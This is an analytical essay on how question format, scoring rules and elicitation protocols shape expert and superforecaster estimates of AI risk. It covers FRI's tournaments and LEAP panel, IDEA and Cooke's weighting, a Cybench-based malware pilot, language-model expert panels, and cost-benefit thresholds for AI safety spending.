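A small difference in how strongly the two groups are pulled towards 50% could explain the gap between their forecasts of extinction by AI. Suppose the superforecasters reported exactly what they believed, while the experts gave 5% of the weight to an even split of 50%. An expert who believed the probability was 0.53%, hardly more than the superforecasters did, would then report 3%, the experts' median. But the same weight would turn a belief of 2% in an AI catastrophe into only 4.4%, far below the experts' 12%. Turning 2% into 12% would take a weight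 of about 21%, and with that weight no expert could have reported a probability of extinction below 10%. A pull towards 50% that is equally strong on both questions therefore can't account for both gaps.

Other kinds of format effect might explain the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on these topics and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. One critic replied that the public's answers had dropped by six orders of magnitude, so the effects could be smaller in both groups and still be large. If a switch to "1 in X" lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI would become about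 1 in 263,000 and the experts' about 1 in 333,000. The disagreement would almost disappear, and both groups would appear unworried.

Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war in percentage points, but the ratio of the specialists' extinction estimates to the superforecasters' was about the same for both risks. This could mean that experts of every kind use the bottom of the percentage scale differently from superforecasters. It could equally mean that specialists tend to worry about what they study, or that the tournament attracted the more worried ones. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who finished may not resemble those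 who started.

Selection seems to explain the gap at least as well as format does. Format could still have biased both medians, and comparing the two groups would not reveal a bias they share. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, FRI listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of its five topics for future research.

### Paying people to predict other forecasters

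Proper scoring rules reward forecasters once the outcome is known, but no one would be alive to be rewarded for correctly forecasting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk for this reason and others, including slow feedback on accuracy and the difficulty of finding nearer events that can stand in for long-run ones.

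Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Each participant predicts the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters, and the payment depends on how close the prediction comes. An invented version might pay

$100 · (1 − (r − m)²)

where r is the prediction and m is the other group's median. The other group is paid in the same way for predicting the first. If the groups can't talk to each other, each participant's best clue to what the others will say is the evidence that all of them can see. The payment thus encourages people to work out what a careful, well-informed person would conclude, even though the event itself may never settle the matter.

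Reciprocal scoring can't remove a bias that everyone shares. Suppose a participant believes the chance of extinction is 0.01% but expects the other group's median to be 1% when the question uses percentages. Predicting 1% would pay best. If the question used a "1 in X" format and the participant expected a median of 1 in a million, predicting 1 in a million would pay best. In both cases, the scoring would reward participants for reproducing the effect of the format.

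This formula also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. A participant who answers 0.01% when the other group's median is 1% loses only about one cent of the $100, despite being off by a factor of 100. A rule that measured errors in factors of ten would give participants a reason to care about the difference.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses to participants whose arguments persuaded others and who predicted others' forecasts well. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

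Projection, the ordinary tendency to assume that others think as we do, could explain why participants with lower estimates were better at predicting other people's views, so this result doesn't establish that their estimates deserve more trust. Suppose the median is 0.4% and every participant's guess about it lies halfway between the median and their own view. Someone who believes 0.4% predicts it exactly, while someone who believes 10% guesses 5.2%. The people near the median will look like the best judges of opinion whether the real risk is 0.01% or 20%. FRI plans to check whether participants who are better at predicting other people's views are also more accurate on the tournament's questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050. A strong relationship would be evidence in favour of the method, though only for the kinds of events whose outcomes can be checked.

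### Vote shares reported as probabilities

FRI also uses other people's opinions to settle questions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), monthly surveys that it began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The respondents were 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

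One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each scenario as best matching what had happened. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. In the first version of the report, Murphy and colleagues described the 23% figure as the chance the average expert gave to the rapid scenario.

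A predicted share of the vote is a different quantity from a probability. The expected share of panelists choosing "rapid" is

P · a + (1 − P) · b

where P is the probability that progress really is rapid, a is the share who will choose "rapid" if it is, and b is the share who will choose it if it isn't. Three respondents with very different beliefs can all arrive at 23%:

| Respondent | P | a | b | Expected share |
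|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the panel to be unanimous and right | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Thinks rapid progress unlikely and expects some disagreement | 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| Rules out rapid progress but expects a minority to see it anyway | 0% | not applicable | 23% | 23% |

The 23% equals the probability of rapid progress only for the first respondent. If a is 85% and b is 10%, an average answer of 23% implies a probability of about 17%. If a is 70% and b is 20%, the same average implies 6%.

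Yarrow Bouchard (2025) raised this objection, among others, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*. Bouchard compares the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0 or 100%, so a respondent who names the most likely figure will say 0 if they think the chance of an eruption is 49% and 100% if they think it is 51%. Neither answer reveals the probability. However, FRI scores the LEAP question by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. A respondent who expects a unanimous panel, and sees a 23% chance that it will pick the outcome in question, should therefore answer 23% even though they are certain that the share won't be 23%.

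Few people would work this out during a survey, and some respondents evidently answered a different question. One forecaster on the panel, who had cited the result in an argument with Bouchard, said afterwards that he had thought the figures were the chance that each scenario would win the most votes.

Murphy, replying in the comments and not on FRI's behalf, defended most of the design. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so FRI needs a way to settle the question before it can reward accurate answers, and a panel vote provides one. He also argued that the report could present the results as probabilities if it made clear that they concerned the best-matching scenario. He was right in the sense that the expected share equals the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". But readers of the first report would have taken 23% to be the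 chance of rapid progress, which is what most of them wanted to know.

By 2 December 2025, FRI had corrected the report and its public summary to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The data remain ambiguous because some respondents probably gave a vote share, some the probability that a scenario would win, and some their own probability of rapid progress. No formula can recover a single belief from these answers. FRI could have avoided this problem by asking for the probability that "rapid" would be the most common choice, which the 2030 vote would settle just as well.

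### Whether the slow scenario was too fast

Bouchard's original complaint was that the scenarios included nothing slower than the slow scenario, an omission Bouchard thought would lead respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would. In the slow scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours. It writes literature reviews at the level of a capable doctoral student, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

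Murphy answered that "best matching" also covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought the scenario had already come true. Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a large grant to FRI, added that experts gave the slow scenario only 28%. He argued that they would have given it more if they had found it far too ambitious as a minimum. Bouchard replied that nobody can detect a wording effect by testing only one wording, and pointed to the AI Impacts survey, where the forecast dates for automating every task and every occupation were decades apart.

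Later evidence on the software part of the scenario supports FRI. METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, reported in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 3 hours and 6 minutes. Models can complete even longer tasks half the time. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, and the result isn't evidence about the part of the scenario involving dishwashers, but the scenario no longer looks like a description of AGI.

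Bouchard's reply to Tereick is still sound, because a list can influence answers even if every scenario on it is realistic. Suppose, for illustration, that respondents put 40% of the weight on an equal split among the three scenarios. The equal split then contributes 13 of the 23 percentage points for "rapid". If FRI added a fourth scenario in which AI stagnates, the split would contribute only 10 points, and the figure for "rapid" would fall to about 20% even though nobody had become less optimistic about AI. FRI could measure the real effect by giving a random half of the panel the longer list.

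### A date that depends on agreement

In 2026 the panel did give probabilities for AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen if it does.

FRI's standard requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same article instead describes the milestone as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of such tasks. A reader who relied on the footnote would think the panel's dates referred to a harder milestone.

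The median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

For a person who gave exactly the median answers, the overall probability of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so 2050 is not the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The probability is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and a straight line between 2050 and 2065 reaches 50% in about 2057. This is only a rough guide to the panel, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year.

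People who doubt that AGI will ever arrive can easily say so when asked about the probability first, but not when answering the fixed-probabilities questions from AI Impacts. However, the LEAP question is still about agreement that AGI has arrived, which could come years after the technology itself if panelists dispute what counts as AGI.

### Baselines and ranges

LEAP's questions about ordinary quantities have more familiar wording problems. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030. Respondents had seen a current figure of 2%, taken from an early draft of another study. A later draft put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues used the midpoint, 4.1%, as their baseline. An expert who expected use to grow ninefold would have said 18% after seeing 2% but about 37% after seeing 4.1%, while one who estimated the 2030 level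 directly might have said 18% either way. The survey responses don't show which approach the experts took, so the report's headline of a roughly fourfold increase depends on the assumption that they would have given the same answer after seeing 4.1%.

The format may also affect how much the experts appear to disagree. LEAP respondents give a median, a 25th percentile and a 75th percentile for each quantity. Murphy and colleagues combined these ranges and attributed 49% of the total variation to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to differences between experts. In the laboratory, though, even when people stated each end of an interval separately, the intervals were only about 62% as wide as they should have been. If LEAP's ranges are too narrow by the same proportion, the variation from individual uncertainty should be about 2.6 times as large, and its share of the total would rise from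 49% to about 71%.

Changes over time are safer to interpret when the wording stays the same. In 2025 and 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 stands for the technology of a century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Any effect of the scale on people's answers was presumably much the same in both years.

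In his exchange with Bouchard in November 2025, Murphy wrote that LEAP was including tests of framing and of the survey environment, and that FRI would share the results. The 2026 article on AGI compares experts, superforecasters and the public, but not different wordings. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from a group that includes several FRI researchers, describes a suitable design. The 1,147 participants, recruited online for a series of seven surveys, answered two sets of questions about uncertain quantities in an early survey and again in a later one with the formats reversed, giving probabilities on one occasion and values on the other. This allows a comparison of the formats within each person, as Hershey and Schoemaker did for gambles. LEAP could test questions about extinction in the same way, using percentages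 and "1 in X" as the two formats, and FRI would know the size of the gap among experts within weeks.

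## Structured expert elicitation in frontier AI risk models

A risk model of frontier AI splits a harmful event into steps and assigns a number to each. For many steps, the number has to come from experts. Analysts in other fields have developed protocols to make experts' answers more accurate, and people who model AI risk have started to adopt them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that the code doesn't define the phrase and that researchers haven't agreed on what it should mean.

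### Protocols for questioning a panel

Most of these protocols descend from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer alone, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi in four stages:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the evidence and gives a first answer alone.
2. Discuss: the experts see each other's answers and talk them over with a moderator.
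3. Estimate: each expert gives a second answer alone.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second answers mathematically, usually by averaging.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. Nobody has to agree at the end.

IDEA uses a four-step question to elicit quantities. For example, an analyst estimating how long a repair will take asks the technician for the lowest plausible number of hours, the highest plausible number, a best guess, and finally how confident the technician is that the true time lies between the lowest and the highest. Asking for the limits first should stop the technician from fixing on a best guess and adding a little to each side. In the last step, the technician assigns a confidence level to an interval they have already given, which people do better than producing an interval for a set confidence level.

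Experts end up with different levels of confidence, so the analyst converts their intervals to a common level, such as 80%:

new lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest) · 80 / confidence

The upper limit works the same way. If the technician gives a lower limit of four hours, an upper limit of nine, a best estimate of six and 60% confidence, the 80% interval runs from about 3.3 to 10 hours. Linear scaling is a convention. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval has to grow by about 52% to go from 60% to 80% confidence, but the formula widens it by only 33%.

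Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried the four-step question on health experts and ecologists in 2010. The experts' 80% intervals contained the true value about 68% of the time, so they were still overconfident, but much less than usual. The four-step question also did better than a three-step version with a fixed confidence level, though the size of the improvement was very uncertain. For the discussion stage, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study by Anca Hanea and colleagues in which discussion made answers more accurate.

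The four-step question doesn't apply to the probability of a single event, because the event either happens or doesn't and there is no true value for an interval to contain. For these events, analysts who use IDEA usually ask for the lowest, highest and best probability and leave out the confidence step. An AI risk model needs many such probabilities, so the evidence for the four-step question applies to only part of the model.

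Averaging treats every expert alike. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, which come from the same field and have answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each seed question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. For a calibrated expert, the four ranges that these mark off should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With N questions, expected shares p and observed shares s, the analyst calculates

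2N · Σ s · ln(s/p)

and looks up the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would score at least this high by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the expert's calibration score. The weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen minimum get no weight.

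Experts' weights can differ greatly. Suppose that, on ten seed questions, the true values all fall between one expert's 5th and 95th percentiles, five on each side of the median. This expert's calibration score is 0.55. If three true values fall below another expert's 5th percentile, three above the 95th and two in each of the middle ranges, that expert's score is about 0.002, roughly 300 times lower. Information scores vary far less, so in practice the method often gives nearly all the weight to the few best-scoring experts.

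In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the method. They calculated the weights from most of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines calibration and information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, though, and calibration on the held-out questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights. That is a doubtful trade for a risk model, where the worst mistake may be to leave out an extreme outcome. Sometimes the weights make little difference, as when Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method in 2019 to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that the weighted median from that study for 2050 under high warming was close to the unweighted one.

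### From a benchmark score to a probability

In their pilot, Murray and colleagues used the stages of IDEA to connect a benchmark score with a probability. In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated the probability that the group would succeed at one step, creating and deploying the malware. They saw that professional forecasters in an earlier study had put this probability at 25% for a group without a language model.

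The benchmark, Cybench, has 40 hacking puzzles, each rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts looked at five, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its language model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. In each round they gave a single percentage without a range, so the pilot used IDEA's stages but not its way of asking about uncertainty.

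The experts worked in two groups. These are the averages of their published final answers for the first four puzzles:

| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B | Experts answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 7 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 7 |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 5 |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 5 |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the probability from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

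The groups disagreed about how much a model that solves hard puzzles would help criminals. Group A thought it would help a great deal because many criminal groups have limited technical skill. Group B thought that the puzzles are isolated challenges, that real malware development is messier, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Settling this kind of disagreement requires evidence about criminals rather than more careful wording.

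Discussion appears to have cleared up at least one misunderstanding. An expert who first answered 75% for the easiest puzzle, well above everyone else, changed it to 30%. But discussion also made each group look more certain than the panel as a whole. For the 244-minute puzzle, Group A's answers narrowed from 40–60% to 55–60%, and Group B's two answers went from 32% and 35% to 33% each, while the gap between the group averages grew from 18 points to 25. If Murray and colleagues had run only one group, they would have seen close agreement on either 58% or 33%, depending on who was in it. With three people in one group and two in the other, chance could have determined which result they saw.

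The baseline and the order of the puzzles could both have influenced the answers. Experts were given a baseline of 25%, and for the easiest puzzle all seven final answers were between 25.5% and 30%. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. But of the five people who answered for both the 42-minute and the 123-minute puzzle, only two raised their estimate, while two lowered it and one kept it the same. Showing the puzzles in random order, and giving some experts a different baseline or none, would measure both effects.

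Some of the wording was also ambiguous. Participants asked how well the company defends itself and how long the criminals have. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts made different assumptions about whether the model solves the puzzle every time or only once. They reasonably excluded two participants' answers after confirming that those participants had misread the question, but an analyst usually can't tell which of the remaining answers rest on a milder misreading.

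### From a probability to a risk estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain how to turn such probabilities into an estimate of harm. The analyst chooses representative scenarios, splits each into measurable parameters, and estimates the parameters for attackers who make little or no use of AI. The analyst then picks indicators, such as benchmark scores, and has experts estimate how each parameter changes with them. The final step is to combine the parameters:

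annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The experts give a most likely value and a range for each parameter. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each parameter from a distribution fitted to these answers, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of possible harm, which can support statements such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

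The malware probability is an example of how an elicited number is used in such a model. Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year. Phishing gets them into the company's systems 10% of the time, groups that have installed malware reach their goal 40% of the time, and each success costs the victim $5 million. These numbers are invented, and the malware probability is the only input that comes from the pilot.

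| What the analyst assumes about the malware step | Probability | Successful attacks a year | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 25% | 10 | $50 million |
| Model solves the 244-minute puzzle, Group B | 33% | 13 | $66 million |
| Same model, average of all five experts | 48% | 19 | $96 million |
| Same model, Group A | 58% | 23 | $117 million |

Group A's probability is less than twice Group B's, but it leads the analyst to attribute about four times as much damage to the language model. That damage is the increase over $50 million, which is about $67 million with Group A's answer and $16 million with Group B's. A small effect of question format on the elicited probability would be magnified in the same way.

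Biases also multiply across parameters. If the format made experts overstate each of the example's six parameters by 20%, the final figure would be about three times its correct value. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but using the same format for every parameter is a reason to expect errors in the same direction.

The analyst also decides how finely to divide the scenario. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, lists 14 categories of tactics, several of which the pilot scenario combines into a single step. This choice matters if experts' answers are biased towards 50%. Suppose a stage consists of five actions, each with a 90% chance of success, so the stage succeeds 59% of the time. Experts who put 80% of the weight on the true probability and 20% on 50% would say 82% for each action, and the five answers multiply to 37%. Asked about the stage as a whole,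 the same experts would say 57%. For unlikely events, splitting makes the estimate more accurate instead. Two actions with a 10% chance each succeed together 1% of the time. The same bias gives an estimate of about 3% if the analyst asks about the actions separately and about 11% if the analyst asks about them together.

Overconfident ranges are harder to notice, because they affect the extremes more than the central estimate. Suppose the experts' 90% ranges for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success each run from half to double the central value. If the three are independent and follow lognormal distributions, the simulation gives a 5% chance that harm exceeds 3.3 times its central value. In the laboratory, people who stated each end of a range separately gave ranges only 62% as wide as they should have been. If the experts' ranges are too narrow by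 the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, the true multiple is 6.9, and average harm rises from 1.3 to 2 times the central value. Murray and colleagues believe that ranges and simulation allow high confidence in a model's overall conclusions, but a simulation can only carry forward the uncertainty that the experts expressed.

### Five levels of harm

The largest recent panel on AI risk, run for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a different format, a three-round Delphi. It took place between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed every round. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic). In later rounds, they could revise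 their ratings after seeing histograms of the panel's answers and other people's reasons. Their earlier answers were already filled in, which saved effort but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

Pragmatic, cost-effective measures would cut the number of risks with an average probability above 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030 from 18 of the 24 to five, though all 24 would stay at 5% or more. The threshold for a catastrophe is one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of human extinction, and the category also includes harms that are difficult to count, such as a global loss of privacy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when survey testers pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that.

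Dividing the points equally among five levels would give each level 20%. The highest estimate in the study was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, so partition dependence is an obvious possible explanation. The researchers did not test for it, but their results limit how strong the effect could have been.

An even spread of points would give every risk a 20% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3 on the five-point scale. Six of the 24 risks had a chance of 10% or less, and the five most severe had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49. For dangerous capabilities, the points below the catastrophic level had an average severity of about 3.1, compared with 2.5 for an even spread over those four levels. False information had almost the same overall severity as dangerous capabilities, but only a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. Experts evidently distinguished between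 risks that will probably do considerable harm and risks with a small chance of doing enormous harm. One expert gave discrimination by AI 70 points for substantial harm, 30 for severe harm and none for the other levels.

The experts may still have been pulled more weakly toward equal shares. If they put a quarter of the weight on equal shares, their estimate for each risk's chance of catastrophe would be three quarters of the evidence-based figure plus 5 points. An evidence-based figure of 2% would become 6.5%, 10% would become 12.5%, and 22% would become 21.5%, so the lowest estimates would be too high and the highest about right. That fits the finding that no risk fell below 5% even with mitigation, although the list includes exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. The average weight can't have been much above 35%, because the experts gave competitive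 dynamics between AI developers a 7% chance of catastrophe with mitigation.

The same floor could have other causes. The average can be 5% if one expert in ten says 50% and the others say zero, and the researchers report that experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The data are public, so anyone could count how many experts gave exactly 20 points to each level, but an experiment would be more conclusive. If a random half of the panel saw the catastrophic level split into three, equal shares would give catastrophe 43% of the points instead of 20%. With a quarter of the weight on equal shares, that half's estimate for dangerous capabilities would rise from 21.5% to about 27%.

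The study allows one comparison between formats, because all 272 experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among these concerns but 20th by average severity. The format may have caused part of the difference, since experts could choose three risks without considering a scale of deaths and dollars. But only self-declared specialists rated severity, so the two rankings also come from different groups.

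### Language models as the panel

Panels like these are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz use language models instead of human experts. Each of their five "experts" is the same model prompted with a different professional background, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The model also acts as mediator, summarising the answers and reasons anonymously before the next round.

Since nobody knows the true probabilities in a risk model, Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on figures they could check, the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result, showed the panel the others, and asked it to estimate the hidden one. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other agents' results was off by 12 to 20 points. The panels' answers correlated with the true rates at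 0.91 to 0.98.

These correlations show that the models had a good deal of information about which AI agents are capable. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark made little difference. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Estimating what criminals could do with a future model requires this kind of extrapolation, so the high correlations are weak evidence that the panels would extrapolate well. The panels' stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

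Lorenz and Fritz also used model panels to repeat three human-expert studies, including the malware pilot. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 points and the Opus panel by 12.8, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Closeness to Group A is evidence that the models were accurate only if Group A was accurate. The model panels also answered questions about the puzzles in the same rising order as the human experts and, like them, could refer back to earlier answers. If this order raised the human estimates, it may also have raised the models' estimates.

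In a study of ransomware, the wording of one question misled most of the simulated experts. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid when a victim pays, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of these figures, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. Their estimates were therefore far too low. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the condition explicitly, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Trying a second wording takes very little effort with models. A human panel could make the same mistake, but the analyst would have to find it in the experts' written reasons and then persuade busy people to answer again.

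The ransom error also shows that different personas don't supply independent opinions. In the first round of that study, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models barely changed, at 4.4. The final spread is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the disagreement between models instead.

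Mentioning what is at stake can also change a model's answer. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small open models on 200 cases, such as a student who might drop out of university. They asked for the probability of the event from the evidence alone. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave the same evidence along with the costs of acting unnecessarily and of failing to act, and asked for both a probability and a decision. To minimise expected cost, the model should act when

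probability ≥ cost of acting unnecessarily / (cost of acting unnecessarily + cost of failing to act)

If unnecessary support for the student counts as a loss of 100 and a missed dropout as a loss of 1,000, intervening is justified only when the chance of dropping out is above about 9%. A model's decision to intervene is inconsistent with its own estimate if that estimate is 4%.

When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. The probabilities also shifted when the costs appeared, by about 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation, although the evidence hadn't changed. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% in three of the six models, but didn't stop the probabilities from shifting. Training on examples of consistent decisions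 reduced both problems.

These models are far smaller than the ones Lorenz and Fritz used, and Yamin and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger models fairly but not perfectly consistent. Their test measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model can act on a wrong probability without contradicting itself. But analysts who use language models to estimate risks can easily avoid the problem by leaving costs and pending decisions out of the prompt, or measure it by asking the same question with and without them.

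### Few questions with known answers

Cooke's method would let analysts check experts on AI risk, whether human or simulated, but it requires seed questions. Murray and colleagues note that few data exist on harm directly traceable to AI. Benchmark results are plentiful and arrive quickly, so an analyst could ask experts to predict the scores of unreleased models. This would identify people who understand AI progress, but it wouldn't have helped to choose between Groups A and B, who disagreed about what a benchmark score means for criminals.

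Uplift studies would provide better seed questions. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system, and experts could predict the result before it comes out. Published figures on cybercrime losses could also be used. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, something in the model is clearly wrong. But that failure wouldn't show which expert or parameter was at fault.

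Ten seed questions are enough to expose serious overconfidence. An expert whose 90% intervals are accurate would miss five or more of ten independent true values only about 0.2% of the time. But checking a very small probability takes hundreds of comparable events. Seed questions can therefore improve estimated ranges for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage much more than they can improve the smallest probabilities in a model of catastrophe.

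Seed questions also take time. At the pilot's pace of 15 minutes a question, ten of them would add two and a half hours to a two-hour workshop that two experts already had to leave early. A panel the size of the 272-expert Delphi could spread the work among its members and use the same seed questions to compare formats. If half the experts gave ranges in one format and half in another, the analyst could compare the ranges with the known answers, then use the more accurate format for the questions that nobody can check.

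## Calculations that show when the method changes a decision about AI

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L that otherwise has probability p. Someone who cares only about average outcomes should take it when the expected loss exceeds the cost:

p · L > C, or p > C/L

A $1 billion safety programme that would prevent a $10 trillion disaster is worth funding if the probability of the disaster is above 1 in 10,000. AI Impacts got medians of 5% and 10% from different wordings of its extinction question. These are 500 and 1,000 times the threshold, so either would justify the programme. The public's answers of 5% and 1 in 15 million lead to opposite decisions, because only the first is above the threshold.

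However far apart the answers from two elicitation methods are, the choice of method changes a decision only when the decision threshold lies between them. For example, if one method gives a 10% probability of a loss and the other gives 5%, a precaution that costs 7% of the loss it would prevent would be worth taking under the first estimate but not the second.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to public spending. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so he calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1%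 of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even if policymakers give no weight to future generations.

The question format can dominate the result of this calculation. Suppose a programme would halve the risk of extinction caused by AI. It is worth $100,000 per person if the risk is 2%, the public's answer when asked for a percentage, but only about 17 cents if the risk is 1 in 30 million, their answer in a different format.

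The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates changes the decision only at some programme costs. With GDP at about $85,000 per person, spending 1% of it every year for 20 years costs $17,000 per person, ignoring discounting. A programme that halves the risk is worth that much if the risk is above 0.34%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is just above this threshold, and the AI specialists' 3% is well above it. If the programme cost 2% of GDP a year, the threshold would be 0.68%, and the programme would be worth funding at the specialists' median but not at the superforecasters'.

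### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The threshold rule counts every dollar equally, which is a poor assumption if AI could make everyone many times richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, therefore measures gains in utility. The utility of a year with consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

A higher γ means more risk aversion, because extra consumption adds less utility. The power curve x^r has the same curvature when γ = 1 − r. Death has a utility of zero, and ū determines how much better it is to be alive. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's average consumption, based on American figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

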